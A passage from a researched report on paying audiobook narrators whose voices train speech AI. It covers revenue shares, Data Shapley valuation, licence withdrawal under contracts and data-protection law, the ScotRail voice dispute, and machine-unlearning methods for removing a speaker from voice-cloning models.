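| $2 million | $360 | $36 | $3.60 |
| $20 million | $3,600 | $360 | $36 |
| $200 million | $36,000 | $3,600 | $360 |

With 1,000 hours of data, the model would have to earn about $9.7 million before her revenue share equalled her session fees. If every performer supplied five hours, 200 people would share the pool. Adding another 200 would halve each person's share, so revenue would have to double to keep their payments the same. Ethovox would owe the newcomers session fees, but its total revenue share would remain 3.6%, so the newcomers' share would come out of the existing performers' share. A percentage that rose with the number of hours, or a cap on the hours in each pool, would protect existing performers better.

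The session fee depends on studio time, while the revenue share depends on how much audio goes into the model. Five hours of usable audio might take eight hours in the studio, which would raise the session fee to $2,635 and leave the revenue share unchanged. The minimum for an existing recording of any length is a one-hour session fee. The narrator of *The Salt Road* could therefore receive as little as $563 for ten hours of audio, compared with $3,227 for ten hours of new studio work. The agreement lets her negotiate for more, and she should, because Ethovox saves the cost of recording.

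The formula uses gross revenue, so Ethovox can't shrink the pool by reporting high expenses. But the pool seems to depend on Ethovox's revenue, not its customers'. If a company paid $100,000 to license the model and then sold $5 million of synthetic narration, the performers would apparently share $3,600. Ethovox pays them quarterly, and the union can inspect its books. Late payments carry penalties that can eventually double the amount owed.

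### Are hours a fair measure?

Payment by the hour is easy to calculate, and a performer can check it. But someone who takes twelve hours to read a novel earns 20% more than someone who reads the same text in ten. An hourly rate also pays the same for the thousandth hour of standard American narration as for the first hour of a dialect absent from the model's training data. *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025) varies the number of speakers, the range of texts, the noise and the speaking style separately, because any of these could affect a speech model.

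Researchers have proposed paying for contribution instead, most often with a method called Data Shapley. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces together. Imagine adding narrators to the training set one at a time and measuring how much each improves the model when she joins. A narrator's value is her average improvement over every possible order of joining. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the formula:

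φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

Here φᵢ is narrator i's value, n is the number of narrators, and the sum covers every group S that doesn't include her. V is the quality of a model trained on a given group's voices, and |S| is the group's size.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carys each record five hours. Anna and Ben read so alike that whichever of them joins first raises the model's quality by 60 points and the second adds nothing. Carys reads in a different dialect and always adds 60. Anna joins before Ben in half of the possible orders, so she and Ben each add 30 points on average. Dividing a $72,000 pool by hours would pay each narrator $24,000, while dividing it in proportion to these averages would pay Anna and Ben $18,000 each and Carys $36,000.

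That result seems fairer, but calculating it exactly requires training a separate model for every possible group of narrators, and 200 narrators can form about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ groups. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* estimates the values from 64 random orders of the narrators, using smaller stand-in models. For 200 narrators, that could still require up to 12,800 training runs.

Data Shapley can also reward copying. If someone replaced Ben's recordings with slightly altered copies of Anna's, the copier would receive $18,000 and Anna would earn half of what she would have without the copies. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) demonstrates this problem using datasets that a "data packager" duplicates, and offers a version of the method that leaves the original creators' total unchanged. Data Shapley doesn't prevent dilution either. According to *A Distributional Framework for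 Data Valuation* (2020), each item's value typically shrinks in proportion as the dataset grows.

Someone also has to choose the quality test. If it used only standard American novels, Carys's recordings might score nothing. *Data Shapley* (2019), which introduced the method, warns that values depend on the learning algorithm, the test and the other data. It expressly does not propose paying people exactly the calculated values.

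Music researchers are working on the related problem of finding the recordings that influenced a particular generated track. Existing methods that do this by making a model unlearn the track rely on approximations and are sensitive to their settings, according to *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026). *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) bases payments on attribution scores for a creator's whole catalogue and recommends that platforms test several scoring methods. The equivalent for speech would be one score per narrator, which is more practical than scoring every sentence. Whether such payments can work at all is disputed. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) takes the position, as stated in its title, that with language models people can do better by gaming such a system than by using it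 as intended.

Even if the price is accurate, the narrator may not receive the money. *WaveCommitments* (2026) describes a market in which software agents trade speech data at prices set using Data Shapley, without revealing the recordings to buyers or the buyers' models to sellers. The seller is whoever holds the recordings, usually the publisher in the audiobook trade.

For now, hours seem the better basis for a contract, because performers can check that arithmetic themselves but couldn't check 12,800 training runs. Both sides could perhaps agree on a higher rate for scarce languages and dialects before recording.

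### What buyers have paid

Publicly known prices vary widely. Ethovox's minimum for an existing ten-hour recording is about $56 per hour of audio, and its session fees come to $349 an hour over five hours. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* cites a listing for a technology company's AI project that offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours of work, or about $4,200 an hour. The article is about the people behind AI voices, so the fee may have been for a voice that listeners would hear, which makes it weak evidence of what anonymous training data costs. Developers have the most reason to pay for what free LibriVox recordings lack, such as trained acting, rare languages or a signed release.

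Earnings from shared replicas are much better documented. ElevenLabs (2026) announced that more than 10,400 people were earning money from its voice library and that total earnings had passed $22 million, double the figure six months earlier. That is an average of about $2,100 each since payments began, including roughly $1,060 each in the latest six months, or about $176 a month.

A few people earn far more than the average. One audiobook producer makes a full-time living from his voice replica, and his daughter left her job to write novels, supported partly by income from hers. The voice actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from the library than from the previous five years of her acting career. ElevenLabs chose these examples to promote the service, and they suggest that earnings vary widely. If the top 1% had received half the money, for instance, everyone else would have averaged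 about $1,070 in total.

### Lost narration work

In NAVA's 2026 survey, 21% of voice actors reported losing work to AI, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Enterprise DNA's *Voice Actors Head to DC as AI Job Losses Hit 21 Percent* (2026). NAVA collected 1,379 responses through social media, voiceover groups and its own contact list (*The State of Voiceover*, 2026). Actors who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covers all voiceover, including advertising and corporate videos, so the figure for audiobook narrators could be quite different.

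Actors can't always tell why work disappears. Some told NAVA that a client had told them about switching to a synthetic voice, which is good evidence of the cause. Others said a client's work had stopped with little or no notice, but those clients might have hired someone else or cut their budgets. A third group had heard synthetic versions of their own voices. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026) also records lost contracts after unauthorized cloning.

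Many synthetic audiobooks probably replace no one. The producer in ElevenLabs' example used AI for his daughter's first novel because they couldn't afford the more than $3,000 that human narration would have cost. But AI narration's tiny share of audiobook revenue is a poor measure of lost work, because a narrator on a flat fee gets paid even if the book sells badly. If just one in twenty of Virtual Voice's first 40,000 titles would otherwise have gone to a human for $2,000, narrators lost $4 million in fees, several times what AI narration earned in all of 2025. The one-in-twenty figure is only an assumption, but it shows how AI narration could take a lot of work from narrators while earning almost no revenue.

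### One payment or continuing payments

A buyout, meaning a single payment for all future use, gives the narrator money she can rely on. Under Ethovox's formula, with 1,000 hours in the training data, a model would need about $117 million in revenue to match the $80,000 buyout for 19 hours. Even the ordinary session fee of $1,747 equals nearly five years of revenue share from a model with revenue of $2 million a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. With a buyout, the narrator also doesn't have to trust the developer's accounts or worry that it will go bankrupt. The developer avoids sending thousands of people payments that cost more to process than they are worth.

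A buyout looks much worse for the narrator if the model succeeds. If revenue were $200 million a year, five hours of audio would earn $36,000 annually under the revenue share, while a narrator who had sold outright for $1,747 would get nothing more. ElevenLabs similarly argues for continuing payments because customers use a voice repeatedly. The argument is sound, although ElevenLabs has a commercial interest in making it and its own payments are low, at $16 for a ten-hour novel.

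The case for royalties is strongest for replicas, because platforms already count each title or character and can pay by that count. A guaranteed minimum per title would also protect a narrator who spent 20 hours editing a book that nobody bought. For base models, developers should probably pay most of the money upfront, since later revenue shares are usually small. A modest share is still worth including in case the model becomes very successful, and because it obliges the developer to record whose audio it used.

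## How a narrator can withdraw a licence

A narrator may regret licensing her voice, perhaps because the payments have shrunk or a customer has used her replica for a book she dislikes. She might want to stop new uses of the replica, the sale of recordings already made with it, the storage of the audio she supplied, or the use of a base model trained on that audio. Different companies often control these activities, and stopping one may not stop the others.

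### New uses of a replica

At ACX, the narrator of *The Salt Road* can stop new audiobooks by turning down offers, because ACX promises that Audible won't use her replica for anything she hasn't approved. Once an offer has been accepted, ACX says she has seven days to cancel, while the author can cancel up to seven days after he receives the finished audiobook. ACX tells authors to give notice within that review period to avoid a cancellation fee. She could therefore spend three weeks on corrections and still lose the job, after her own right to cancel has expired.

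ElevenLabs asks people to choose a notice period when they share a voice in its library. A narrator can remove her replica at any time, but customers who have already added it can keep using it until the notice period ends, which ElevenLabs says gives them time to switch to another voice. She can lengthen the period later but can't shorten it, and deleting her account doesn't end it early.

Customers also keep everything they generate before the 30-day notice period ends, which gives them a reason to stockpile. A publisher that learned a narrator was leaving could generate a hundred ten-hour novels in that time. At the default rate in ElevenLabs' 2025 guide, the narrator would earn $1,620 in total, and the publisher could keep selling the recordings.

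According to SAG-AFTRA, if a performer leaves Narrativ, the marketplace for advertising replicas, the company must delete her replica and the recordings used to create it. This is the clearest provision for leaving in any of these agreements, but SAG-AFTRA (2024) and Narrativ committed only to discuss renewing their agreement in good faith after March 2025.

### Audiobooks already on sale

Once an audiobook is finished, the narrator usually has no right to take it off sale. Under ACX's *Audiobook Production Standard Terms* (2021), which cover older productions, she assigns all her rights in it to the author, who can transfer them to anyone. She can end the contract only during production, for example if the author doesn't send a manuscript within three business days or if his word count is wrong by 20% or more. Missing the final deadline also lets either side end the contract without a fee.

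The same terms let the author buy himself out before he approves the finished recording. For a ten-hour novel on a simple royalty share, he would owe the narrator $1,100. She has no equivalent right to pay him and leave.

How long the book stays on sale depends on the author's agreement with Audible, to which the narrator is not a party. ACX's *Book Posting Agreement* (2021) sets an initial term of seven years for books produced through ACX, then renews for a year at a time unless the author or Audible gives 60 days' notice. The narrator's royalty share covers only the initial seven years, so from the eighth year the book could apparently stay on sale without earning her anything.

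Authors who submit a finished recording can withdraw it more easily. ACX's *Audiobook License and Distribution Agreement* (2021) lets them ask to end distribution once the book has been on sale for 90 days, and Audible processes the request in about 30 days. Customers can still download copies they have bought. According to ACX's *Choose a distribution option*, revised agreements apply from 26 May 2026 to new users, newly claimed titles and titles in the new royalty model.

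In practice, a narrator who wants a finished book withdrawn has to persuade the author. A narration contract could instead limit how long the author may sell the recording, as advertising contracts commonly do. SAG-AFTRA says its waiver for personalized AI audio advertisements requires a producer to stop using a replica when the "maximum period of use" expires.

### Source audio and base models

That waiver also requires the producer to delete "all copies of the voice" at the same point, unless the performer has agreed otherwise in writing. Crabtree-Ireland, in *New waiver provides protective terms for the use of digital technology*, told union members that deletion happens at the end of the employment relationship. These dates could be far apart, since a performer might finish her only recording session in an afternoon while the advertiser has paid to use the replica for a year. The waiver's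 wording is the safer guide, and it allows a producer to ask for longer storage in the contract the performer signs.

ACX's guide to replicas doesn't mention deleting the recordings that narrators submit, or any way to stop ACX from using them to develop its technology. ElevenLabs users can opt out of training in their account settings at any time, according to BAA Atlas' *Does ElevenLabs train on your data?*, which quotes the company's May 2026 privacy policy. Opting out should keep a narrator's recordings out of later training, but it doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

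Ethovox's performers consent for as long as the company uses its base model, and the agreement gives no individual performer a right to withdraw, even with good reason. In return, SAG-AFTRA obtained a share of revenue that lasts as long as the consent does. A performer who claimed to have ended her contract anyway couldn't take the dispute to the union's arbitration procedure and would probably have to go to court.

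| Arrangement | New uses of a replica | Recordings already made | Source audio | Base-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX voice replicas | She declines offers, or cancels within seven days of acceptance | Stay on sale under the author's agreement with Audible | No deletion terms in the guide | ACX may use her recordings for development |
| ElevenLabs' Voice Library | End after the notice period | Customers keep them | No separate deletion terms in the library's rules | She can opt out of future training |
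| Narrativ | She declines each one or leaves | No recall promised | Deleted if she leaves | Forbidden |
| Union advertising waiver | She can opt out of any advertisement | Replica use ends after the maximum period | Copies of the voice deleted then, unless she agrees otherwise | Only with the union's consent |
| Ethovox | Forbidden without new union terms | No recall promised | No deletion date | Consent lasts as long as Ethovox uses the model |

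### Withdrawing consent under data protection law

Narrators whose data comes under EU or UK data protection law may have a right to withdraw that their contracts don't mention. If a company relies on a narrator's consent to process her personal data, she can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. She can't give up this right by contract. Once she withdraws consent, the company must stop the processing and must usually delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it.

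A narrator's ability to withdraw depends on that ground, and speech companies have chosen different ones. Deluxe, a dubbing company, models a freelancer's voice only with explicit written consent, according to its *Privacy Policy*. PolyAI, which makes voice assistants for companies' telephone lines, relies on its legitimate interests. An actor can object to that, but PolyAI's *Voice Actors Privacy Notice* (2025) warns that the company may have compelling reasons to continue. PolyAI keeps recordings for the full term of the rights the actor has granted.

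A narrator is in the weakest position when a company relies on its contract with her to justify using her recordings, because she has no consent to withdraw and the right to object doesn't apply. RWS, a language services company, does this with recordings that actors made for Papercup, a synthetic voice company that is now part of RWS. In its *Privacy Notice for Papercup Voice Talent*, dated March 2026, RWS tells the actors that it licenses their recordings to clients for training AI. RWS says this use is necessary to fulfil the purposes in their agreements. Actors who thought they had agreed only to a synthetic voice for Papercup could dispute that, because a company can rely on a contract only for uses the contract requires.

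Even where a narrator can withdraw consent, the withdrawal applies only from then on. If a company trained a replica on Monday with her valid consent, the training doesn't become unlawful when she withdraws on Friday. Otherwise nobody could safely rely on consent, because a change of mind could turn years of past work into a breach.

Storing a narrator's recordings after she withdraws consent is new processing, and so is selling another copy of an audiobook in her voice. Each needs its own legal ground. A publisher would probably rely on its contract or its legitimate interests to keep selling finished audiobooks, and national laws also make exceptions for artistic expression. The operator of a voice replica would find it harder to justify offering it for new books if the operator had relied only on her consent.

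A developer can generally keep using an anonymous base model after a narrator withdraws her licence. If the model still contains her personal data, the developer may need to remove that data from the weights, which is much harder than deleting a file.

Kyutai, a French non-profit laboratory, is unusually direct about these limits. It invites people to donate recordings for training speech models, for a public dataset, or for both. In its *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy*, Kyutai promises to delete a donor's recording from its own database and from the published dataset if she withdraws. People who have downloaded the dataset must check for withdrawals, but Kyutai admits that it can't guarantee they will stop using her voice. The policy contains no promise to retrain models. A donor who wants a real chance of withdrawing later should therefore refuse publication at the start.

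### Gayanne Potter and ScotRail

Gayanne Potter spent years trying to withdraw her voice from ReadSpeaker, the Swedish company behind ScotRail's Iona announcements. She had recorded for it in 2021. Two years later a friend sent her a link to ReadSpeaker's website, where she found Iona for sale. She asked the company to stop using her data and offered to repay her fee, which she called minimal. The company refused, according to STV News' *Actress says ScotRail’s new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission*. In May 2025 she discovered that ScotRail had put Iona on its trains.

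Potter and ReadSpeaker disagreed about what she had permitted. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reports that Sky News saw correspondence in which the company appeared to assure her agents that it would never sell the recordings to anybody else. ReadSpeaker replied that a "very clear contract" let it use synthesized voices for businesses and organizations. Both statements could be true, because a company can sell speech generated by a synthetic voice without selling the recordings used to make it, so an agent who wants to rule out both kinds of sale has to ask about each.

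Potter also argued that data protection law required her consent. According to BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told her the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. Yet ReadSpeaker's *Privacy Notice* now says people in the UK can complain to that office. The notice names the Swedish data protection authority as the company's lead regulator, so a complaint there might have been more productive.

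Potter would still have faced two obstacles in Sweden. In its current notice, ReadSpeaker treats voice actors as vendors and relies on its contracts with them, so there may have been no consent to withdraw. The company also says that its synthetic voices aren't personal data because they are blends that nobody can link back to an actor. That is hard to reconcile with Potter's certainty that Iona's voice was hers. However, the notice is more recent than her recordings and may not describe how the company made Iona.

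Public pressure achieved more than her legal arguments. ScotRail first said it had no plans to remove the voice. After the matter came up in the Scottish Parliament, the government agency Transport Scotland said ScotRail would introduce an alternative as soon as practicable, BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* reported in August.

*ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025) describes Iona's replacement, an AI voice introduced in December 2025 and based on ScotRail employee Vannessa Sloan, who recorded for it over 18 studio sessions. ScotRail again worked with ReadSpeaker and called the new system "ethically produced", according to Rail Technology Magazine. It planned to replace Iona across its trains during 2026.

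Potter therefore got her voice removed from one customer's plans, but ReadSpeaker's website was still offering it for sale as Iona when the new announcer launched, according to Russell in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row*. Potter said she could do little about this because her contract pre-dated modern voice cloning and the company was in Sweden. Most narrators would have less leverage, because ScotRail belongs to the Scottish government and has to answer to politicians, whereas a self-published author using a stock voice may never receive a complaint.

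### When a developer fails or is sold

A narrator with a good exit clause may find that the company that agreed to it no longer exists. Bloomberg Law reported that Lovo went bankrupt in 2026 while Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were suing it over copies of their voices. A bankruptcy trustee may be able to sell a speech company's recordings, voice replicas and model.

A buyer normally gets only the rights the failed company had, and Lehrman and Sage dispute that Lovo had any right to sell their voices. A buyer that sold speech in those voices in New York would need Lehrman's and Sage's written consent, just as Lovo did, but they would have to find out who had bought the files before they could enforce this. The trustee can also abandon assets that aren't worth selling, which might leave recordings in a cloud account with nobody responsible for deleting them.

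US bankruptcy law gives narrators little specific help. It restricts the sale of some personal information if the bankrupt company promised in its privacy policy not to transfer it, but this rule protects people who bought something for personal or household use. It generally wouldn't cover a narrator who supplied recordings as work. She also can't safely rely on a clause that ends her licence if the company goes bankrupt, because US courts generally don't enforce clauses triggered by insolvency itself. An exception applies to some contracts legally considered too personal to transfer to a stranger, and a voice licence might qualify.

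Ethovox's agreement handles a change of owner more carefully than the other arrangements here. If Ethovox sells or transfers its rights in the model, the performers' consent lapses. It resumes only if the buyer signs an agreement to take over Ethovox's duties and SAG-AFTRA accepts the buyer. The union can refuse for any reason. The buyer must keep paying the performers their share of revenue and protecting the model, and the union can seek a court order if the payments stop. SAG-AFTRA can also demand financial guarantees from Ethovox on 30 days' notice, which would be most useful if it did so before the company ran short of money.

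The protection has gaps. The buyer can decline to take over the duty to cover performers' legal liability. The duty then stays with Ethovox and may be worthless if Ethovox has failed. Buying the whole company rather than the model might not trigger the clause, because Ethovox would still hold the rights. A bankruptcy court also might not let the consent lapse if that made the model, probably the company's most valuable asset, impossible to sell.

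Privacy notices tend to let a developer share voice data as part of a sale of its business. Kyutai tells voice donors that their data may pass to a successor, including through bankruptcy. PolyAI may show actors' data to a prospective buyer examining its business. Actors who recorded for Papercup now have to send their requests to RWS, a company many of them probably never chose to work with.

### A stable catalogue or a way out

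Authors and publishers have good reasons to oppose letting narrators withdraw easily. Suppose the novelist who wrote *The Salt Road* has released four novels in the narrator's replica and is finishing the fifth. If she could withdraw her licence for all of them at a month's notice, he would lose all four editions. Replacing them with live readings at $400 per finished hour would cost $16,000, which he might not be able to afford. A publisher with hundreds of titles in one voice would be taking a risk that few investors or retailers would accept.

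The narrator has equally good reasons not to license her voice forever. She can't predict what a replica will be able to do in ten years, or whether it will take the bookings she lives on. Potter, for example, didn't foresee that ReadSpeaker would use her 2021 contract to put her voice on trains. A buyout might compensate a narrator for some of that uncertainty, but money is a poor remedy if the replica is reading books that damage her reputation.

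Much of this conflict comes from treating withdrawal as a single decision. If the narrator refuses to let her replica read the fifth novel, the author has to find another voice, which will annoy some listeners but harm him far less than losing the first four. Deleting the source audio does him no direct harm, although the platform may need it to rebuild the replica when its speech model changes. Taking finished books off sale does the most damage, so it makes sense for authors to insist on a fixed period for those and be more flexible about new titles.

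ElevenLabs offers narrators a potentially higher rate for a longer notice period. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee customers all the stability they pay for, because the company can remove any shared voice at any time, with or without notice. A publisher could therefore lose the voice used for a series even if the narrator wanted to keep it available.

Authors object to permanent licences when asked to grant them. Findaway announced terms that included an irrevocable licence, which would have outlasted an author's account. Many rights holders took steps to cancel their contracts, and Findaway backed down, according to Writer Beware's *Outrage Over New Terms of Use at Findaway Voices Forces Change*.

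## Removing a voice from a trained model

When a licence ends, a developer may still hold the narrator's voice in audio files, a speaker embedding, the weights of a fine-tuned replica and the weights of a base model. It can delete the audio, the embedding and the replica directly if it knows where all the copies are. In a 2023 lawsuit on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, the US government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's Alexa voice recordings, the company deleted them from some databases but kept them in others.

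A voice replica is easiest to erase if the developer trained separate weights for each narrator. If the developer instead fine-tuned one model on five narrators and one of them leaves, it has to delete that model and fine-tune the base model again on the other four narrators' recordings.

Removing a voice from the base model is much harder. Every speaker in the training data influenced the same weights, so no group of weights reflects only the ten hours of *The Salt Road*.

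### Removing her data and preventing imitation

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates two aims that policymakers and researchers often confuse. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, while suppression stops the model from generating particular outputs.

Meta's Voicebox, a zero-shot voice cloning model, learns to fill in missing stretches of speech using the text and the audio on either side. Trained on thousands of speakers, it can continue almost any voice from a short sample. Even if a developer removed every trace of a narrator's recordings from the weights of such a model, a customer with a clip of her audiobook could still clone her voice.

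A developer could stop a model from imitating a narrator while keeping everything else it learned from her recordings, such as where a reader pauses in a long sentence. That would do little for a narrator who objects to having contributed to the model at all.

### Retraining without the narrator

The surest way to remove a narrator's data from a model is to delete her recordings and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Her recordings then have no influence on the new weights, unless the remaining data includes copies of them or synthetic speech from the old model.

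*Do Not Mimic My Voice* tested whether removing speakers from the training data stops a model from imitating them. The study trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 speakers, then trained it again from scratch without ten of them. Speaker-recognition software scored how closely the generated speech matched the voice in the reference clip the model was given to imitate. On this scale, two real recordings of the same person average 0.66, and recordings of two different people average 0.09. The original model scored 0.708 for the ten speakers, and the model trained without them scored 0.687.

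Retraining therefore did almost nothing to prevent imitation, and it required repeating all 500,000 training steps. For a model the size of OmniVoice, a developer would have to process nearly 581,000 hours of speech again to remove ten hours. If the developer was already going to train a new version, leaving out the narrator's recordings takes almost no extra work, but the narrator has to wait for that version. Retraining also doesn't change copies of the old model that other people have downloaded, or models they have built on it.

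### Training in separable parts

A developer can reduce the retraining needed for later removals by planning for them before training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a method called sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. The developer divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each part alone. The developer adds each part's data one slice at a time, saving the model's weights before each new slice. If someone withdraws, the developer deletes her data, returns to the weights saved before the slice containing it was added, and retrains only that model from there.

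Splitting OmniVoice's 581,000 hours into 20 equal parts would give each model about 29,000 hours to train on. Removing one narrator would then mean redoing, on average, half of one model's training, or about 2.5% of the whole. This works only if the developer puts all of the narrator's recordings in the same part. The amount of retraining also grows as more people leave, since ten narrators spread randomly over the parts would affect about eight of the 20 models.

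The main drawback comes when the models are in use. All 20 have to process every request, so generating an audiobook takes about 20 times as much computing, as the formula in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) implies. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method as impractical for large language models because storing, retraining and running so many models takes too many resources, and a large speech model would have similar problems.

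Combining the models' outputs is also awkward for synthetic narration. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) covers speech classification, where a majority vote among the models can decide the answer. Twenty narrations of a sentence would differ in timing and melody, and averaging them would produce blurred speech. A developer could instead average the models' predictions at each step of generation, but the systems in these studies don't work that way.

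*FlexOlmo* (2025) divides a text model by data owner, which might suit publishers better. Each owner starts from the same public model and trains an additional module on its own data. The developer combines the modules, and removing one guarantees that its owner's data no longer affects the result. A publisher could contribute a module trained on its audiobooks and withdraw it when its licence ended. If a single narrator left, the publisher would have to rebuild its module without her recordings. The guarantee also doesn't cover the public model, which would have to exclude her recordings from the start.

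Both methods remove her data as thoroughly as full retraining does, but a speech model built this way could still clone her voice from a clip.

### Training a model not to imitate someone

Speaker unlearning directly targets a model's ability to imitate a voice. The best method in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, starts from a trained model and uses the fact that VoiceBox reads a text in a random voice when given no reference clip.

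The researchers keep the original model as a "teacher" and train a copy of it. When the copy receives a clip of someone who has asked for removal, they train it to match speech that the teacher generated from the text alone. When it receives a clip of anyone else, they train it to imitate that person as before. The copy minimizes a weighted sum of its errors on the two tasks:

total error = 0.2 × error on other speakers + 0.8 × error on removed speakers

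The voices are deliberately random because someone could reverse a fixed disguise. If the model always lowered the narrator's pitch, for example, someone could raise it again and recover her voice.

The researchers compared several methods of removing the same ten speakers as in the retraining test. Word errors are the share of words that transcription software got wrong in speech generated from the removed speakers' clips.

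| Method | Similarity, removed speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Reversing the training on their recordings | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushing the output away from the original model's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Using other people's recordings as targets | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
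| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Teacher-Guided Unlearning reduced the similarity between the generated speech and the removed speakers' voices to nearly the level found between strangers, and did little damage to the other voices. The method with 47.2% word errors also had a low similarity score, but that was because it generated noise. Similarity scores were nearly the same whether one, three or ten speakers were removed (0.164, 0.159 and 0.169). When 25 people rated the similarity of the voices from 1 to 5, the average for removed speakers fell from 4.44 to 1.28.

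Removing a speaker hardly affected other people with similar voices. The researchers chose clips of other people that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a removed speaker, and the similarity of the model's speech to those people fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. If a narrator with a common voice type asked for removal, other narrators with similar voices could probably still use the model.

The procedure is much less suited to honouring a speaker's withdrawal of consent. It starts from weights already trained on her recordings and changes how the model responds to her voice, without trying to undo what the model learned from her. It also uses about 15 minutes of her speech, so the developer has to train on her voice again to suppress it.

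The researchers also tried to reverse the unlearning. Further training with 15 minutes of audio from each of the ten speakers brought their similarity back to 0.735, although the model then became poor at imitating anyone else. With one minute each, the attempt failed. They conclude that someone with only a short sample couldn't practically recover a voice. This is less reassuring for an audiobook narrator, because anyone can buy ten hours of her speech. But a person with that much audio could instead fine-tune a different model, which no change to this one would prevent.

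The method has also done worse on another model. Lee and colleagues applied the original researchers' code to F5-TTS, an openly available zero-shot model, and removed ten speakers. Similarity for the removed speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, while similarity for other speakers fell from 0.678 to 0.549. The training took 430 hours on two graphics processors. Lee and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they measured similarity with different software, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those for VoiceBox. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that success on one model will carry over to others.

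### When removals accumulate

The 2025 experiments removed all the speakers at once, but narrators would withdraw at different times. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed speakers one after another and found that each new removal brought back the voices removed earlier. Three of these researchers had worked on the original study, so they were reporting a serious failure of their own method.

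The table compares Teacher-Guided Unlearning with CORTIS, its proposed replacement. Before any removals, the model scored 0.721, 0.674 and 0.866 for the three speakers and 0.649 for other voices. Excluding outliers, pairs of real recordings scored at most 0.32 when the speakers were different and at least 0.46 when the speaker was the same.

| Similarity after each removal | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
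|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-Guided: speaker 1 | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| Teacher-Guided: speaker 2 | – | 0.198 | 0.546 |
| Teacher-Guided: speaker 3 | – | – | 0.180 |
| Teacher-Guided: other voices | 0.624 | 0.563 | 0.582 |
| CORTIS: speaker 1 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
| CORTIS: speaker 2 | – | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| CORTIS: speaker 3 | – | – | 0.124 |
| CORTIS: other voices | 0.602 | 0.553 | 0.557 |

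The model could imitate speaker 1 again because the second round of training rewarded it for imitating everyone except speaker 2, and a model that is good at imitating people in general will imitate speaker 1 too. The developer could prevent this by including speaker 1 in every later round, but it would have to keep the recordings she wanted deleted. The work would also grow with each request. One removal took 29 hours on two processors, while redoing all three removals together took 87.5 hours.

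CORTIS avoids keeping the recordings by limiting which weights each removal can change, and in what direction. It first scores every weight:

score = importance for removing the new speaker ÷ greatest importance for other voices or any earlier removal

It then trains only the 30% of weights with the highest scores. After each training step, it also cancels any part of the change that runs along directions used in earlier removals:

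δ ← δ − UUᵀδ

Here δ is the change to the weights, and the columns of U are the earlier directions. Without this correction, the values for speakers 1 and 2 had risen to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third removal.

The third removal took 3.5 hours with CORTIS. After five removals, all five removed speakers were still below 0.18, but other voices had fallen to 0.527. Kim and colleagues emphasize that there was no sudden collapse. Other voices lost about 0.019 per removal between the first and the fifth, and at that rate they would drop below 0.46 at around the ninth. This projection is rough because the decline was uneven, but a commercial library could easily receive nine removal requests in a week.

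CORTIS also keeps more about each person than its description suggests, because the developer can delete their recordings but must store the importance scores and directions calculated from them. The study tested only VoiceBox and didn't examine whether an attacker could recover a voice using this stored information or further training.

In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) removed larger groups of speakers at once from another model, StyleTTS2. They trained it to respond to a removed speaker's clip with the voice characteristics of a randomly chosen permitted speaker. Scores on their similarity scale run much higher, and even speech in a different person's voice scores about 0.63. They also calculated a separation score, the chance that the model imitates a random permitted speaker more closely than a random removed one. A score of 0.5 means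 the removal made no difference.

| Speakers removed | Their similarity before | Their similarity after | Other voices after | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The method nearly stopped working when it had to remove 100 speakers. A version with an extra penalty for resembling removed speakers raised separation to 0.95 for one speaker, but only to 0.64 for 100. It also made the speech generated from removed speakers' clips harder to understand, with 7.9% word errors in the single-speaker test. Garbled speech may be acceptable if the model only has to avoid imitating a removed speaker.

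Lertpetchpun and colleagues also warn that the replacement voice may resemble someone else who asked for removal. With 15 speakers removed, the output's average similarity to the closest of the other 14 was 0.91, above the 0.86 at which the software treats two clips as the same person. Permitted speakers' voices also scored 0.91 in the same comparison, so this doesn't prove that removed voices are leaking into the output. The software may rate many different voices in this collection as alike.

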